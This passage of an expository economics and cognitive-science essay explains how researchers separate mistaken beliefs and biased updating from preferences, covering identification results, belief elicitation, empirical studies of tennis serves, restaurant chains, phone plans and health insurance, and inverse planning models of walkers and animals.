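
- Rewards and beliefs stay the same over time, so people don't learn.
- The researchers know the discount factor and the distribution of the passing circumstances that affect each choice.
- One action has a reward of 0 in every situation.
- The researchers know what people believe about the consequences of one action in at least one situation.

If there is no final period, people in the same situation choose the same way every year, so researchers have no changes over time to learn from. An and colleagues then need another variable, such as an interest rate. People must know how this variable actually moves, it must move independently of the situation they may be wrong about, and the reward must change linearly with it. Any nonlinearity in how the log odds of their choices change with the variable must then come from their expectations about the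 future. The variable needs at least two more values than there are situations, and the researchers must know everything people believe about the consequences of one action.

In simulations with a final period, An and colleagues gave people wrong beliefs and then estimated their rewards as if the beliefs were right. The estimates were off by 27%, 40% and 22%, and increasing the sample from 300 to 2,500 people did not reduce the errors. Estimating beliefs and rewards together gave reward estimates close to the true values.

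They then applied the method to American survey data on women aged 39 to 60, treating 60 as the final year of work. They sorted household income into three groups, with cut-offs at $17,000 and $150,000, and assumed that high-income households with a working wife had correct beliefs. The estimates suggest that low-income households overestimate the chance that their income will rise, and high-income households overestimate the chance that theirs will fall. The estimated reward for working is highest for middle-income women, whereas assuming rational expectations makes it highest for high-income women. The 2018 working-paper version estimates that correct beliefs would raise the share of low-income women working at 55 from 45.9% to 47.5%, and would make high-income women about 6% less likely to work.

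Some of the estimated beliefs are hard to accept. High-income households in which the wife does not work are estimated to believe there is a 45% chance that their income will fall from over $150,000 to under $17,000 within a year, while the actual rate in the data is 0.7%. It seems more likely that the estimate partly reflects something other than beliefs.

The zero reward for staying at home is one possible cause, because it implies that a wife at home gains nothing directly from a high income. Suppose a high income in the example is worth an extra 1 to the household whether or not the wife works. Choices in the final year stay the same, but a high income is now worth 1.92 more than a low one, and the same 55% implies that working raises the chance of a high income by 11 percentage points instead of 23. A seemingly harmless change to the assumed preferences can therefore halve the estimated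 belief. An and colleagues acknowledge that fixing one reward in this way can bias predictions about new policies, but they keep the assumption because it is standard.

Because the beliefs never change, the method can detect a wrong model of the world but not a wrong updating rule.

### When the prior may be wrong

*Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models* (Kristensen and Zhu, 2026) studies what an observer can learn about people who start from an unknown and possibly wrong prior but then update correctly. It uses a model of what economists call rational inattention, in which getting better information takes effort and people decide how closely to look before they choose.

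Suppose a shopper is choosing between a familiar brand, worth 0, and a new one, which is worth 1 if the batch is good and −1 if it is bad. Let k be the cost of information, here 1. In this model,

log odds of buying the new brand = lean + value of the new brand / k

The lean is the log odds of the shopper's overall chance of buying the new brand, averaged over what they think the batches are like. Two shoppers with different priors would behave like this:

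| Shopper's prior that a batch is good | Lean | Buys when the batch is good | Buys when the batch is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 73% | 27% |
| 61% | 1 | 88% | 50% |

The log odds are 1 and −1 for the shopper in the top row, and 2 and 0 for the optimist below. The gap is 2 for both because subtracting cancels the lean. An observer who later learns which batches were good can therefore measure the difference in value between good and bad batches, relative to the cost of information, without knowing the shopper's prior. Kristensen and Zhu prove in general that the uncertain part of the payoff and the cost of information are both identifiable, up to a choice of units, even if the prior is unknown and wrong.

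The part of the payoff that the shopper knows in advance, such as how much they like the packaging, is much harder to identify. Suppose half of all batches are good, and the observer assumes the optimist knows this. The optimist's purchases exactly match those of a well-informed shopper who gets an extra 0.2 from the new brand whatever its quality, so the observer will mistake the optimism for a taste for the brand.

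Knowing the prior solves this problem, even if the prior is wrong. If the observer doesn't know it, Kristensen and Zhu need the strong assumption that the known part is the sum of a function the observer already knows and unknown functions of separate variables. With enough variation in the data, the observer can then recover both the known part and the prior.

All this assumes that people with the same observed characteristics are alike. If they also differ in ways the observer can't see, the uncertain part of the payoff is still identifiable. But Kristensen and Zhu find no general way to recover the known part when the prior is unknown, and think one is very unlikely to exist. They can recover it under further assumptions if the prior is close enough to the truth. How close it must be depends partly on how smoothly the unseen differences vary across people.

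The observer must also know which variables affect the known payoff, the uncertain payoff and the cost of information, which is a lot to know about a real shopper. The result is still encouraging for anyone who mainly wants to know how much people care about quality, because a wrong prior does not bias that estimate. It is less helpful for studying the conservative ticket buyer, who starts with the right prior but updates it incorrectly.

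### Bets before and after the evidence

An updating rule is easiest to identify when the same person bets both before and after the evidence arrives. Suppose someone gives three horses chances of 60%, 35% and 5%, then learns only that the favourite did not win. Before the news, they value a ticket on the second horse at seven times a ticket on the third. Bayes' rule keeps this ratio at 7. If it falls to 4.7, the person has compressed the odds (7^0.8 ≈ 4.7) and now gives the two horses chances of 83% and 17% instead of 87.5% and 12.5%. The observer doesn't need to know what the prize is worth to the person, as long as it is worth the same whichever horse wins, because its value cancels when one ticket price is divided by the other.

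This kind of compression is one case of a theory in Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Inertial Updating*. A person who learns something considers all the beliefs that are consistent with it and adopts the one closest to the prior. People can differ in how they measure closeness. Some measures give Bayes' rule, and others give under- or overreaction. Dominiak and colleagues show that a person's choices fit the theory if they meet three conditions:

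- Before and after every piece of news, the person maximises expected utility with the same tastes.
- The person ignores whatever the news has ruled out.
- There are no cycles in what different pieces of news lead the person to rule out.

The last condition is weak because people who never rule out anything that the news leaves open will satisfy it, however much they over- or underreact. In its general form, the theory lets an observer infer beliefs from bets but hardly predicts what those beliefs will be. The version with compressed odds does make predictions, for example that the odds between two horses after some news should not depend on which other horses could still win.

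Kovach's mixture rule violates the second condition. Someone who follows the rule keeps a share w of their prior, including the part that the news has ruled out. With w = 0.375, they would still give the beaten favourite a 0.375 × 60% = 22.5% chance of having won. The most they would pay for a ticket on that horse would fall from 60% of the prize's value to 22.5%, and dividing the new price by the old one gives w. Someone who follows the two-weight rule and believes the news would pay nothing for the ticket.

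This gives the observer another way to distinguish the two rules in the original ticket example, even if w varies with the evidence. After two good signals, the observer could offer a ticket that pays 100 only if both signals had been bad. Two bad signals had a 31% chance beforehand, so the mixture rule predicts a price of about 12, while the two-weight rule predicts 0. It would be strange to pay 12 for a ticket that has clearly lost, unless the buyer doubted the signals. Kovach suggests that conservatism may be a cautious response to information of uncertain reliability.

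Kovach also works out which patterns of choice the mixture rule allows. Suppose a woman agrees that alternative energy is better than coal if climate change is happening. If she favoured coal at first, she may stick with it after hearing evidence of climate change. But if she already favoured alternative energy, the evidence must not turn her towards coal. If someone's choices always follow this pattern and maximise expected utility, those choices determine the prior, the utility function up to its scale, and a value of w for each piece of evidence that could have turned out otherwise. The observer can check whether w is constant by finding an event that two different pieces of news both rule out. A bet on that event should be worth the same after either piece of news.

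These results need many bets from the same person, and few people make that many outside a laboratory. Like the solution to the ticket example, they also assume that news changes people's beliefs but not their preferences.

### Asking people what they believe

Researchers can also ask people what they believe. If the ticket buyer says that G is 75% likely and pays 75 for the ticket, the payout must be worth 100. This method needs only one condition, and the observer doesn't need to know the prior, the signals or the updating rule.

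To encourage careful and honest answers, researchers often pay for accuracy. A scoring rule sets the payment so that people who want to earn as much as possible on average do best by reporting what they really believe. The quadratic rule, for example, pays someone who reports a probability q

100 × (1 − (1 − q)²) if the event happens, and 100 × (1 − q²) if it doesn't

Someone who believes 75% earns 81 on average by reporting 75%, and 79 by exaggerating to 90%. This small difference gives them little incentive to answer carefully.

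Risk aversion also distorts the answers. People who dislike risk can reduce it by reporting a probability nearer 50%, which makes the two possible payments more alike. If the utility of money is its square root, someone who believes 75% does best to report 69%.

Köszegi and Rabin describe a procedure that avoids this problem by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. The person names a number q, and a computer draws a random number r between 0 and 1. If r is below q, the person wins a dollar with probability 1 − r if the event happens. Otherwise, they win a dollar with probability r if it doesn't happen. For someone who believes the event has probability p, the bet on it is better when

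p × (1 − r) > (1 − p) × r

which simplifies to p > r. The best q to name is therefore p itself. Since the person either wins the dollar or doesn't, their attitude to risk makes no difference.

A dollar must still be worth the same to the person whether or not the event happens. The woman whose husband is ill believes he has a 10% chance of recovering but would report 25%, the same wrong answer an observer would infer from her bets. A question with no money attached would avoid this distortion but give her less reason to think hard.

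Some economists have already used survey answers about people's expectations in models of choices over time. An and colleagues cite van der Klaauw and Wolpin's study of retirement saving, which used people's expectations about how long they would work and live, and Wang's study, which used smokers' expectations about their lifespans to explain why they smoke. But few surveys ask such questions, and researchers can no longer ask the people in historical records.

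Any error in the reported belief carries over to the estimated preference. If the ticket buyer believes 25% after bad news but rounds it to 20%, the observer will divide 25 by 0.2 and infer a value of 125 instead of 100. The wording of the question also affects the answer, as the experiment with imaginary firms showed. People may also give answers that justify what they do. Smokers who know the risk and smoke anyway might understate it to an interviewer, and a researcher who believed them would attribute their smoking to a mistaken belief instead of a preference.

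One useful check is whether the reported belief also predicts how the person bets for a prize they have no special reason to want.

### Assumptions, data and results

| Approach | Main assumptions | What the observer sees | What the observer can identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket prices after mirrored news | Value doesn't depend on the news; start at 50%; good and bad news treated alike | Prices after good and bad news | Value of the payout; γ or w if the form of the rule is known |
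| Köszegi and Rabin | Money is worth the same in every state; the mistake carries over to other choices | Bets on events with known probabilities, then other choices | The mistaken belief, then the preference |
| Duraj | Prizes are worth the same in every state | Choices from many sets of options, and the outcomes | Beliefs, tastes and whether the beliefs are right |
| An and colleagues, with a final period | Fixed beliefs and rewards; known discount factor; one reward set to 0; some beliefs known | Choices over several consecutive periods | Beliefs about what actions lead to, and rewards |
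| An and colleagues, with no final period | As above, with all beliefs about one action known, and an extra variable that people understand and that affects rewards in a straight line | Choices at many values of the extra variable | Beliefs about what actions lead to, and rewards |
| Kristensen and Zhu, unknown prior and no unseen differences between people | Correct updating; costly information; known roles for each variable | Choices, and variables that affect payoffs and the cost of information | The uncertain part of the payoff and the cost of information; the known part and the prior only under strong extra assumptions |
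| Kovach | Expected utility; beliefs lie between the prior and the Bayesian posterior | Many bets before and after the evidence | Utility, prior and w for each piece of evidence |
| Dominiak and colleagues | Expected utility with unchanged tastes; people ignore what the news rules out | Many bets before and after the evidence | Utility and the belief after each piece of news |
| Reported beliefs | The report matches the belief behind the choice | A report and a price | Value of the payout |

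## How much do estimated preferences change once biased beliefs are allowed?

When An and colleagues allowed for wrong beliefs, a different income group appeared to gain most from work, but some of the estimated beliefs were hard to accept. Other economists have studied cases where they knew more about either the goal or the beliefs, including studies of tennis players, hamburger chains, mobile-phone customers and employees choosing health insurance. These four studies deal mainly with wrong beliefs, and none measures an evidence weight like γ.

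### Tennis players, whose goal is known

Professional tennis players want to win, so researchers can treat the goal as known and use players' choices to estimate their beliefs. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues did this in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (2024), using point-by-point records, compiled by volunteers, that show whether each serve went to the receiver's left, right or body. The main analysis covers ten server-opponent pairings on hard courts, including matchups with Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic.

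One player serves throughout a service game, which goes to the first player with at least four points and a lead of two. Anderson and colleagues estimated the odds in these games in two ways. First, they used only how often a serve in each direction landed in and how often the server then won the point. Second, they added the server's choices and estimated what odds would make those choices a sensible way to win. They modeled the choices with the Boltzmann formula, using the chance of winning as the value of each option.

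The estimates implied little noise in servers' choices. A server who chooses with little noise but keeps varying the direction must think the three directions are about equally good. But the results implied large differences between them, which a better strategy could exploit. Small advantages also add up over a game. If a server's chance of winning each point rises from 50% to 55%, their chance of winning the game rises from 50% to 62%.

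| Server and opponent | Service games won | Win rate implied by the server's estimated beliefs | Win rate with the best serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federer against Nadal | 80% | 75% | 89% |
| Nadal against Federer | 79% | 64% | 88% |
| Nadal against Djokovic | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| Djokovic against Nadal | 83% | 80% | 94% |
| Murray against Djokovic | 72% | 58% | 87% |

The beliefs in the third column come from a model in which the server plans for the whole game. This model implies that Nadal expected to win 64% of his service games against Federer when he was winning 79%, which is hard to believe, and Anderson and colleagues reject the model for nearly all the servers. A model in which the server plans only for the current point fits better in most cases, and its implied win rates are close to the real ones.

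Using the odds estimated from results, Federer would win 89% of his service games against Nadal whether he planned one point at a time or the whole game. Anderson and colleagues therefore attribute most of the lost games to wrong beliefs about which serves work, rather than an inability to plan. Their model holds those beliefs fixed, so it can't be used to tell whether they come from a wrong prior, a wrong model or a wrong updating rule.

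The size of the possible gains is doubtful. The best strategy picks a direction in each of 298 situations, but most pairings have only 100 to 200 service games. Some directions will look best by luck, so a strategy that always picks the apparent best will look better than it is. Anderson and colleagues tested their strategy against 500 random variations of the estimated odds, and it still beat the players' own. But the variations were centred on the same estimates the strategy was designed to exploit, so the test doesn't remove the problem. Working out the strategy from half of the matches and testing it on the other half would be more convincing.

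The evidence that serve directions differ in their chances of winning the point also depends on letting those chances vary with the previous two first serves. Without that, the researchers could reject equal chances for only two of the ten pairings. Yet for eight of the ten, they found no significant effect of earlier serves on the results of later ones. They suggest that receivers cancel the effect by changing position. If so, a server would have little to gain by exploiting it.

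A reviewer also objected that players know things the records omit, such as how tired they are. Anderson and colleagues reply that their strategies would win more often on average even without that knowledge. This answers the objection only if their estimates of the gains are right.

### The same sport, with a taste instead of a mistake

Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, uses data from the same volunteer project but makes the opposite assumption. Players are perfect maximisers in this model, so any departure from the best way to win points must reflect something else they want. Dupuy studies how much risk players take on a serve. A risky serve misses more often but wins more points outright, while a safe one leads to more rallies. The model gives players the utility

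chance of winning the point + δ × chance of winning it in a rally

where δ is the extra value of winning in a rally (not the prior weight). Dupuy estimates a positive δ for 119 of 151 players, and for 76 of them it is statistically significant. Without this taste, the players would win about 0.4 percentage points more of the points on their serve. That would raise their chance of winning a match by 2.4 percentage points and their expected prize money at the 2025 US Open by $33,000, or 13.5%.

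A false belief could produce the same caution. Suppose 95% of safe serves land in, and the server wins 14% of those points outright and 40% in rallies. Suppose 85% of risky serves land in, and the server wins 27% of those points outright and 35% in rallies. The server then wins 51.3% of all points with the safe serve and 52.7% with the risky one, so a server who cares only about winning should take the risk.

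A server who chooses the safe serve anyway may think the risky one goes in only 82% of the time, which would cut its success rate to 50.8%. An observer who assumes the server knows the true rate will conclude that a rally win is worth at least 17% more to the server than an outright win.

Dupuy supports the taste explanation with players' comments about enjoying the game. Dupuy also notes that top players spend about 90% of their training on rallies from the back of the court, although servers win roughly 45% of their points on unreturned serves. But someone who practises rallies all day might also overrate their chances of winning one. Telling players their true odds would be a better test, because only those who had misjudged the risk should then serve more boldly. A coach also needs to know which explanation is right, because a player who simply enjoys rallies doesn't need correcting.

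### Burger King's forecasts of McDonald's

In the second study, *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020) infer both profits and beliefs from firms' decisions about where to open restaurants. They examine whether firms correctly predict what their rivals will do, using McDonald's and Burger King in Britain from 1991 to 1995, a few years after Burger King arrived there.

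Aguirregabiria and Jeon (2018), in *Firms' Beliefs and Learning*, describe a puzzle in data on McDonald's and Burger King. When McDonald's decided whether to open another restaurant in an area, it took account of how many Burger King had there, but Burger King hardly responded to the number of McDonald's restaurants. Competition from McDonald's might have done Burger King little harm, or Burger King might have misjudged what McDonald's would do next.

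To separate these explanations, the researchers need something that affects McDonald's decision but has no direct effect on Burger King's profit. If Burger King responds to it, it must be because Burger King expects McDonald's to respond. Consider three towns that differ only in how cheaply McDonald's can open there:

| Town | True chance that McDonald's opens | How often Burger King opens | Log odds that Burger King opens |
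|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 73% | 1.0 |
| B | 40% | 65% | 0.6 |
| C | 60% | 65% | 0.6 |

In a simple one-period version of the problem with β = 1,

log odds = constant − harm × believed chance that McDonald's opens

If Burger King's beliefs were right, the log odds would fall by the same amount from A to B as from B to C. They fall by 0.4 from A to B and don't change from B to C, so at least one of the beliefs is wrong. This inference doesn't require knowing how much McDonald's harms Burger King.

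Researchers must know some of Burger King's beliefs to measure the harm from competition. If Burger King is right about towns A and B, the harm is 0.4 / 0.2 = 2, and it believes the chance in town C is 40% when it is actually 60%. A researcher who assumes all three beliefs are right and fits a straight line will estimate the harm at 1, half the true value.

The real study used two such variables. One was the number of restaurants a firm had in the area the year before, which affects its cost of opening another. The other was the distance to its nearest restaurant elsewhere, since restaurants that are close together are cheaper to run. In an early version of the work, *Identification and estimation of dynamic games* (2012), Aguirregabiria and Magesan assumed that firms forecast correctly in areas close to their rival's existing restaurants, and left beliefs about more distant areas unrestricted.

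The test rejected the hypothesis of correct beliefs for Burger King but not for McDonald's. According to Aguirregabiria and Jeon, Burger King mostly underestimated the chance that McDonald's would open a second restaurant where it already had one. As in the example, the estimated effect of competition was smaller under the assumption of correct beliefs. Correct beliefs would have raised Burger King's profits by almost 3% in 1991, but this gain had almost disappeared by 1995.

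This pattern would fit a firm learning about its rival. But the study doesn't explicitly model learning, so it examines Burger King's wrong beliefs without estimating how the firm updated them.

The main doubt is whether the variables assumed to affect only McDonald's also affect Burger King. McDonald's may have built more restaurants where people like hamburgers, and Burger King would profit from that demand too. Burger King might open near McDonald's because it correctly expected good business, even if it also expected strong competition. The researchers allowed for differences between areas that firms can see and researchers can't, but this may not remove the problem entirely. Their measure of the harm also depends on having some beliefs they can trust.

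A similar study by Xie, which Aguirregabiria and Jeon also review, found an error in the same direction in China. Xie examined whether KFC and McDonald's kept their restaurants open all night, and rejected the hypothesis that KFC's beliefs were correct. Each chain benefited more from staying open if the other did too. Assuming correct beliefs would have reduced the estimate of this effect by more than half.

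### Phone customers and insured employees

Grubb and Osborne (2015), in *Cellular Service Demand*, studied a panel of phone bills from student accounts at an American university. A customer's choice of plan is evidence of how much they expected to call, and the later bills show how much they did call. On average, customers underestimated both how much they would call and how much their calling would vary.

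Both errors can make a small plan look too attractive. Suppose one plan costs $40 a month for 300 minutes, plus 40 cents for each extra minute, and another costs $60 for 600 minutes. A customer who expects to use exactly 300 minutes every month will choose the first. If they actually use 350 minutes every month, they will pay $60, the same as on the larger plan. But if they use 200 minutes in one month and 500 in the next, they will pay $80 on average, although their average use is still 350. An observer who assumed that the customer had correctly predicted their use would have to attribute the choice to some other preference for the small plan.

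Grubb and Osborne estimated that the false beliefs cost customers an average of $42 a year. They also modeled an agreement that required phone companies to alert customers who exceeded their allowance. In the model, companies respond by raising monthly fees, which leaves the average customer about $33 a year worse off. If customers had no biases, the agreement would have little or no effect.

In this model, customers start with wrong beliefs about their own calling and underestimate how much it varies, but they learn from their bills by Bayes' rule. The study therefore does not cover biased updating. Its students may not be typical customers. The $33 figure also depends on a prediction of how phone companies would respond, which is much harder to observe than a customer's bill.

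Handel and Kolstad (2015), in *Health Insurance for "Humans"*, linked employees' health plan choices and medical claims at a large firm to a survey of what they knew about the plans. One plan had generous coverage, and the other offered a financial benefit but left employees to pay more of their own medical costs. Many employees chose the generous plan even though they would have been better off financially with the other. In a standard model, this choice implies strong risk aversion.

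The survey suggested that misinformation was part of the reason. For example, some employees thought the generous plan covered more doctors, when both plans covered the same ones. Suppose the cheaper plan would save an employee $500 a year on average, but they wrongly think it would mean giving up a doctor they value at $600 a year. They will refuse it even if they don't mind risk. An observer who assumes the employee knows the facts will conclude that they would pay at least $500 a year to avoid the risk.

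When Handel and Kolstad included the survey answers and the expected hassle of the cheaper plan, they estimated much lower risk aversion. Lower risk aversion means that an employer who moves everyone to the cheaper plan does less harm by exposing them to extra risk. The survey measured wrong and missing information, but not how people revise their beliefs.

The survey answers may also depend partly on preferences. Someone who would never give up generous coverage has little reason to learn about the alternative, so their preference may explain both their ignorance and their choice. Comparing informed and uninformed employees would then exaggerate the effect of information. An experiment that gave the correct facts to randomly chosen employees would avoid this problem.

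### Two cases closer to wrong updating

Two further studies in Aguirregabiria and Jeon's review are about how people use evidence. In the first, Goldfarb and Xiao examined when restaurant owners in Texas closed down. Good weather raises a restaurant's revenue temporarily but does little to predict its future. Experienced owners seemed to know this, since at the same level of revenue they were more likely to close if the weather had been good. Among inexperienced owners, weather did not help predict closures once the researchers accounted for revenue. These owners seemed to treat revenue from good weather as a sign of lasting success.

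If an inexperienced restaurant owner stayed open after weak sales in good weather, an observer who assumed the owner had accounted for the weather might conclude that the owner loved running a restaurant. Goldfarb and Xiao instead model owners as updating their beliefs correctly, except that they may ignore the weather because considering it takes effort. They estimate that limited attention led the owners of more than 3% of the restaurants to make the wrong decision about closing.

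The second study, by Jeon, comes closest to estimating an updating rule. It examines how container-shipping firms forecast demand when they decide whether to invest in ships. Jeon estimated investment costs separately, using shipbuilding and scrap prices, and could then infer from the firms' investments how they used past demand. In their forecasts, a ten-year-old observation counted about 45% as much as the latest one. If the weight declines at a steady rate, each year's demand counts about 92% as much as the next year's.

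Firms gave older demand figures less weight, which made investment rise and fall more sharply with demand. This weighting isn't necessarily a mistake, because old figures should count for less if the market has changed, and Jeon found that demand had become more volatile. Researchers can infer the weights firms use from investment data, but they also need a view of how demand behaves to judge whether those weights are wrong.

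### Which conclusions change?

| Case | If researchers assume correct beliefs | If they allow wrong beliefs | Practical difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis serves | Players must be choosing noisily or wanting something besides winning | Players want to win but misjudge their serves | Whether better information would help them |
| Hamburger chains | Competition does less harm | Competition does more harm | Correct forecasts would have raised Burger King's profits by almost 3% in 1991 |
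| Phone plans | Alerts have little or no effect | Alerts cost customers about $33 a year through higher fees | Whether to require alerts |
| Health insurance | High risk aversion | Much lower risk aversion | Whether moving employees to the cheaper plan does much harm |

The changes are large enough to matter in all four cases, but they go in different directions. Burger King underestimated a threat, so estimates that assume accurate beliefs made the threat look less harmful than it was. Some employees imagined drawbacks in the cheaper plan, so they looked more risk-averse than they were. Researchers therefore can't correct every estimate by a standard amount, and need to know what the people they are studying got wrong.

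The insurance result is the most convincing one about preferences because the researchers had direct evidence of what employees knew. In tennis, preferences are still hard to separate from mistakes, even with detailed records and a known goal.

Correcting the estimated preferences may not be enough to predict the effect of a new policy. In their review *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models*, Koşar and O'Dea (2022) point out that models using survey answers about people's expectations hold beliefs fixed when predicting a policy's effects, unless they also describe how beliefs form. For example, someone may save a lot because they are patient or because they expect their state pension to be cut. A survey can reveal the fear of a cut and so prevent researchers from overestimating the person's patience. But if the government then guarantees the pension, a model with fixed beliefs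 will predict no change in saving, even if the guarantee convinces the person that they can afford to save less.

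## How do joint models of beliefs and values work?

To predict how savers will respond to a pension guarantee, a model has to include how their beliefs change as well as what they want. Joint models include both. A researcher writes a program that behaves like a person, with adjustable settings for values, starting beliefs, updating and choice noise, and looks for the settings that make the real person's behaviour most probable. The recipe has five steps:

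1. Choose a prior over the unknowns: the person's values, starting beliefs, updating weights and choice precision.
2. Take one combination of these and work out what the person would believe after each piece of evidence.
3. Work out how probable each action would be, given those beliefs and values.
4. Multiply the probabilities of the actions the person really took. The result is the likelihood of that combination.
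5. Do the same for every other combination, and use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of all of them together.

The observer uses Bayes' rule in the last step to reason about the person, whatever rule the person uses to reason about the world.

Suppose an observer knows that β is 0.1 and considers three accounts of the ticket buyer equally likely. All three predict a highest price of 75 after two good signals. The buyer accepts a price of 70 after two good signals and, after two bad ones, accepts 15 but refuses 40.

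| Account | Buys at 70 after good news | Buys at 15 after bad news | Refuses 40 after bad news | Probability after all three choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value 83, γ = 1 | 62% | 34% | 96% | 34% |
| Value 100, γ = 0.5 | 62% | 73% | 82% | 63% |
| Value 150, γ = 0 | 62% | 99.8% | 3% | 3% |

The first choice doesn't help the observer distinguish between the three accounts, because all three give it the same probability. The other two choices almost rule out the buyer who ignores the signals. If the observer kept offering the ticket at 15 after bad news, about 14 choices would on average favour the true account over the Bayesian one by 100 to 1.

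An assistant can act on these probabilities without waiting for certainty. The average value across the three accounts is now 96. After good news, the correct probability is 90%, which makes the ticket worth about 86 to the buyer. So the assistant will buy it at 80, unlike the assistant that assumed Bayesian beliefs.

### When people have to find things out

The ticket buyer makes one choice at a time and gets the news without having to look for it. A doctor who suspects a disease has a harder problem, because the doctor sees only test results, which are sometimes wrong, and must keep deciding whether to order another test or make a diagnosis. Computer scientists call this a partially observable decision problem. The person has only clues about the real situation, and some actions are worth taking mainly for the information they provide.

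The usual way to solve such a problem is to plan in terms of beliefs instead of situations. The value of taking action a with belief b is

Q(b, a) = expected immediate reward + d × Σ P(o | b, a) × V(b′)

where o is a signal the person might get next, b′ is the belief they would then hold, and d is the discount factor. A test is worth ordering if the beliefs it could lead to are worth enough to cover its cost.

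If the observer has seen the same evidence as the person, each combination of settings θ usually leads to a single sequence of beliefs. If not, the observer has to consider everything the person might have seen:

P(actions | θ) = Σ over signal sequences Π P(o_t | s_t) × P(a_t | b_t, θ)

Here s_t is the real situation at time t, which this version assumes the observer knows, o_t is the person's signal, and a_t is the action. The updating rule in θ determines the belief b_t from the previous belief, the previous action and the new signal. Suppose the observer knows that G holds but not which single signal the ticket buyer saw. There was a 75% chance that the signal was good. The real buyer would accept a price of 50 with a probability of 79% after a good signal and 21% after a bad one. The likelihood of a purchase is therefore 0.75 × 79% + 0.25 × 21%, or 65%.

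The number of sequences in this sum grows quickly. With two possible signals at each step, 20 steps allow more than a million sequences. Researchers can reduce the computation by rounding beliefs to a grid and adding up the probabilities one step at a time, or by sampling sequences instead of summing over all of them.

The other large computation is the planning problem, which the observer has to solve again for each θ. Rawat and Rust explain that the work in each step of a standard fast method grows with the cube of the number of situations. If an animal can hold ten levels of belief about each of two food boxes, there are 100 combinations of beliefs, and a step takes about a million operations. With five boxes, there are 100,000 combinations, and a step takes about 10^15 operations.

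Economists often avoid solving the planning problem repeatedly by first estimating from the data how often people choose each action in each situation. In its basic form, this shortcut requires the observer to see the situation, but here the situation includes the person's beliefs, which the observer can't see.

Zolnouri and Cayci found that errors in the observer's approximation of an agent's beliefs carry over to the inferred reward.

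### A walker who is mistaken or tempted

Evans and colleagues kept their restaurant maps small enough to check every combination of values for the unknowns on a grid. The unknowns are how much the walker likes each restaurant, which restaurants the walker thinks are open, how noisy the walker's choices are, and how strongly the walker prefers rewards that come soon.

The model divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is the strength of the person's preference for sooner rewards. Suppose k is 1. A doughnut is worth 10 when eaten and −6 one step later, when the walker regrets it. A vegetarian meal is worth 2 when eaten and 6 one step later. When the doughnut shop is six steps away and the café eight, the doughnut is worth 10/7 − 6/8 = 0.68 and the meal is worth 2/9 + 6/10 = 0.82, so the walker sets off for the café. When the doughnut shop is one step away and the café three,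 the doughnut is worth 10/2 − 6/3 = 3 and the meal is worth 2/4 + 6/5 = 1.7.

A walker who doesn't foresee this change will take the shortest route, past the doughnut shop, and give in, while one who does may take a longer route to avoid temptation. When the model includes both kinds of walker, one who heads for the café but ends up with a doughnut was probably either tempted or choosing very noisily. A tempted walker must like the café slightly more than the doughnuts.

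The researchers compared these inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew all the facts and usually went to the café. They rated temptation as the best explanation of the doughnut trip, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the detour. In another, 71 people who were not told this each wrote an explanation for one of the two trips. Their three most common kinds of explanation were also the model's top three. Both the people and the model favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation. The model did so because temptation explains the route only for a narrow range of utilities, so it predicts the route badly on average and Bayesian inference gives it less weight.

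In the last experiment, the walker ended up at the doughnut shop on two trips and at the café on one. The model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. When temptation was left out of the model, the inferred preference was for doughnuts, and the café trip could only be explained as noise.

The judges' 54% has a margin of error of seven points, so it is compatible with an even split. Agreement with human judges shows only that the model's reasoning matches people's, and the model and the judges could both be wrong about the walker. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard.

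In this model, the walker's starting belief about what is open can be wrong, but the walker always updates it by Bayes' rule. The model therefore can't represent a walker who sees that the noodle shop's windows are dark but gives this too little weight.

### An animal that misjudges its surroundings

Neuroscientists want to know what an animal believes at each moment so that they can look for signs of those beliefs in its brain. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) infers the beliefs by assuming that the animal acts rationally given a model of the world that may be wrong. It estimates that model together with the animal's rewards and penalties.

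They tested the method on a simulated animal with two food boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and a coloured light on each box roughly indicates whether there is any inside. Walking between the boxes and pressing a button to open one both carry a penalty.

In the first box, food has a 15% chance of appearing at each step and a 5% chance of disappearing, but the animal thinks these figures are 20% and 10%. Three steps after it empties the box, there is a 37% chance of new food, ignoring the colours. The animal puts the chance at 44%, so it tends to try the button too soon. An observer who assumed that the animal's beliefs were correct might conclude that it found the button less tiring than it did.

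The animal also thinks the lights are more informative than they are. Given the number of colours and the wrong probabilities in the simulation, it treats the two most extreme colours as a Bayesian with the right model would if γ were about 1.1 for one and 1.3 for the other. A wrong model of the evidence can therefore look like overinference, but only in the pattern that the model allows.

To fit the settings, the researchers alternated between using their current guess to work out what the animal probably believed at each moment and adjusting the guess to make its actions more probable given those beliefs. After 5,000 time steps, the estimates were close to the true settings. But the fitted animal expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the original did, and a higher penalty for pressing the button offset these errors.

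Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to limited data. An animal simulated with the estimated settings behaved much like the original, choosing similar actions and waiting similar times between them. This result is encouraging for predicting behaviour, but it also shows that an error about beliefs can partly offset an error about costs over thousands of actions.

*Rational thoughts in neural codes* (Wu, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to simulated brain activity as well as behaviour, and again recovered the simulated agents' settings.

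Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, extended it to smooth movement. Their simulated animal steers through a virtual landscape and earns a reward for stopping close enough to a "firefly" that flashes once and disappears. The animal can judge its speed only from how the ground's texture seems to flow past. The observer sees the animal's path but not what it perceives.

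The researchers trained neural networks to plan well under a range of settings, so they didn't have to solve a new planning problem for each guess at the settings. They also drew 50 samples of what the animal might have perceived, instead of considering every possibility. With 500 trials, the estimates closely matched the true settings. The error shrank roughly with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it took about four times as many trials.

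*Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen, 2022) describes the first use of the method on experimental data, which came from monkeys steering with a joystick. Nobody knows a real monkey's true settings, so researchers can't repeat the recovery tests they ran on simulated animals. They can still check whether the estimates predict new behaviour, but the button example shows that accurate predictions may reveal little about preferences.

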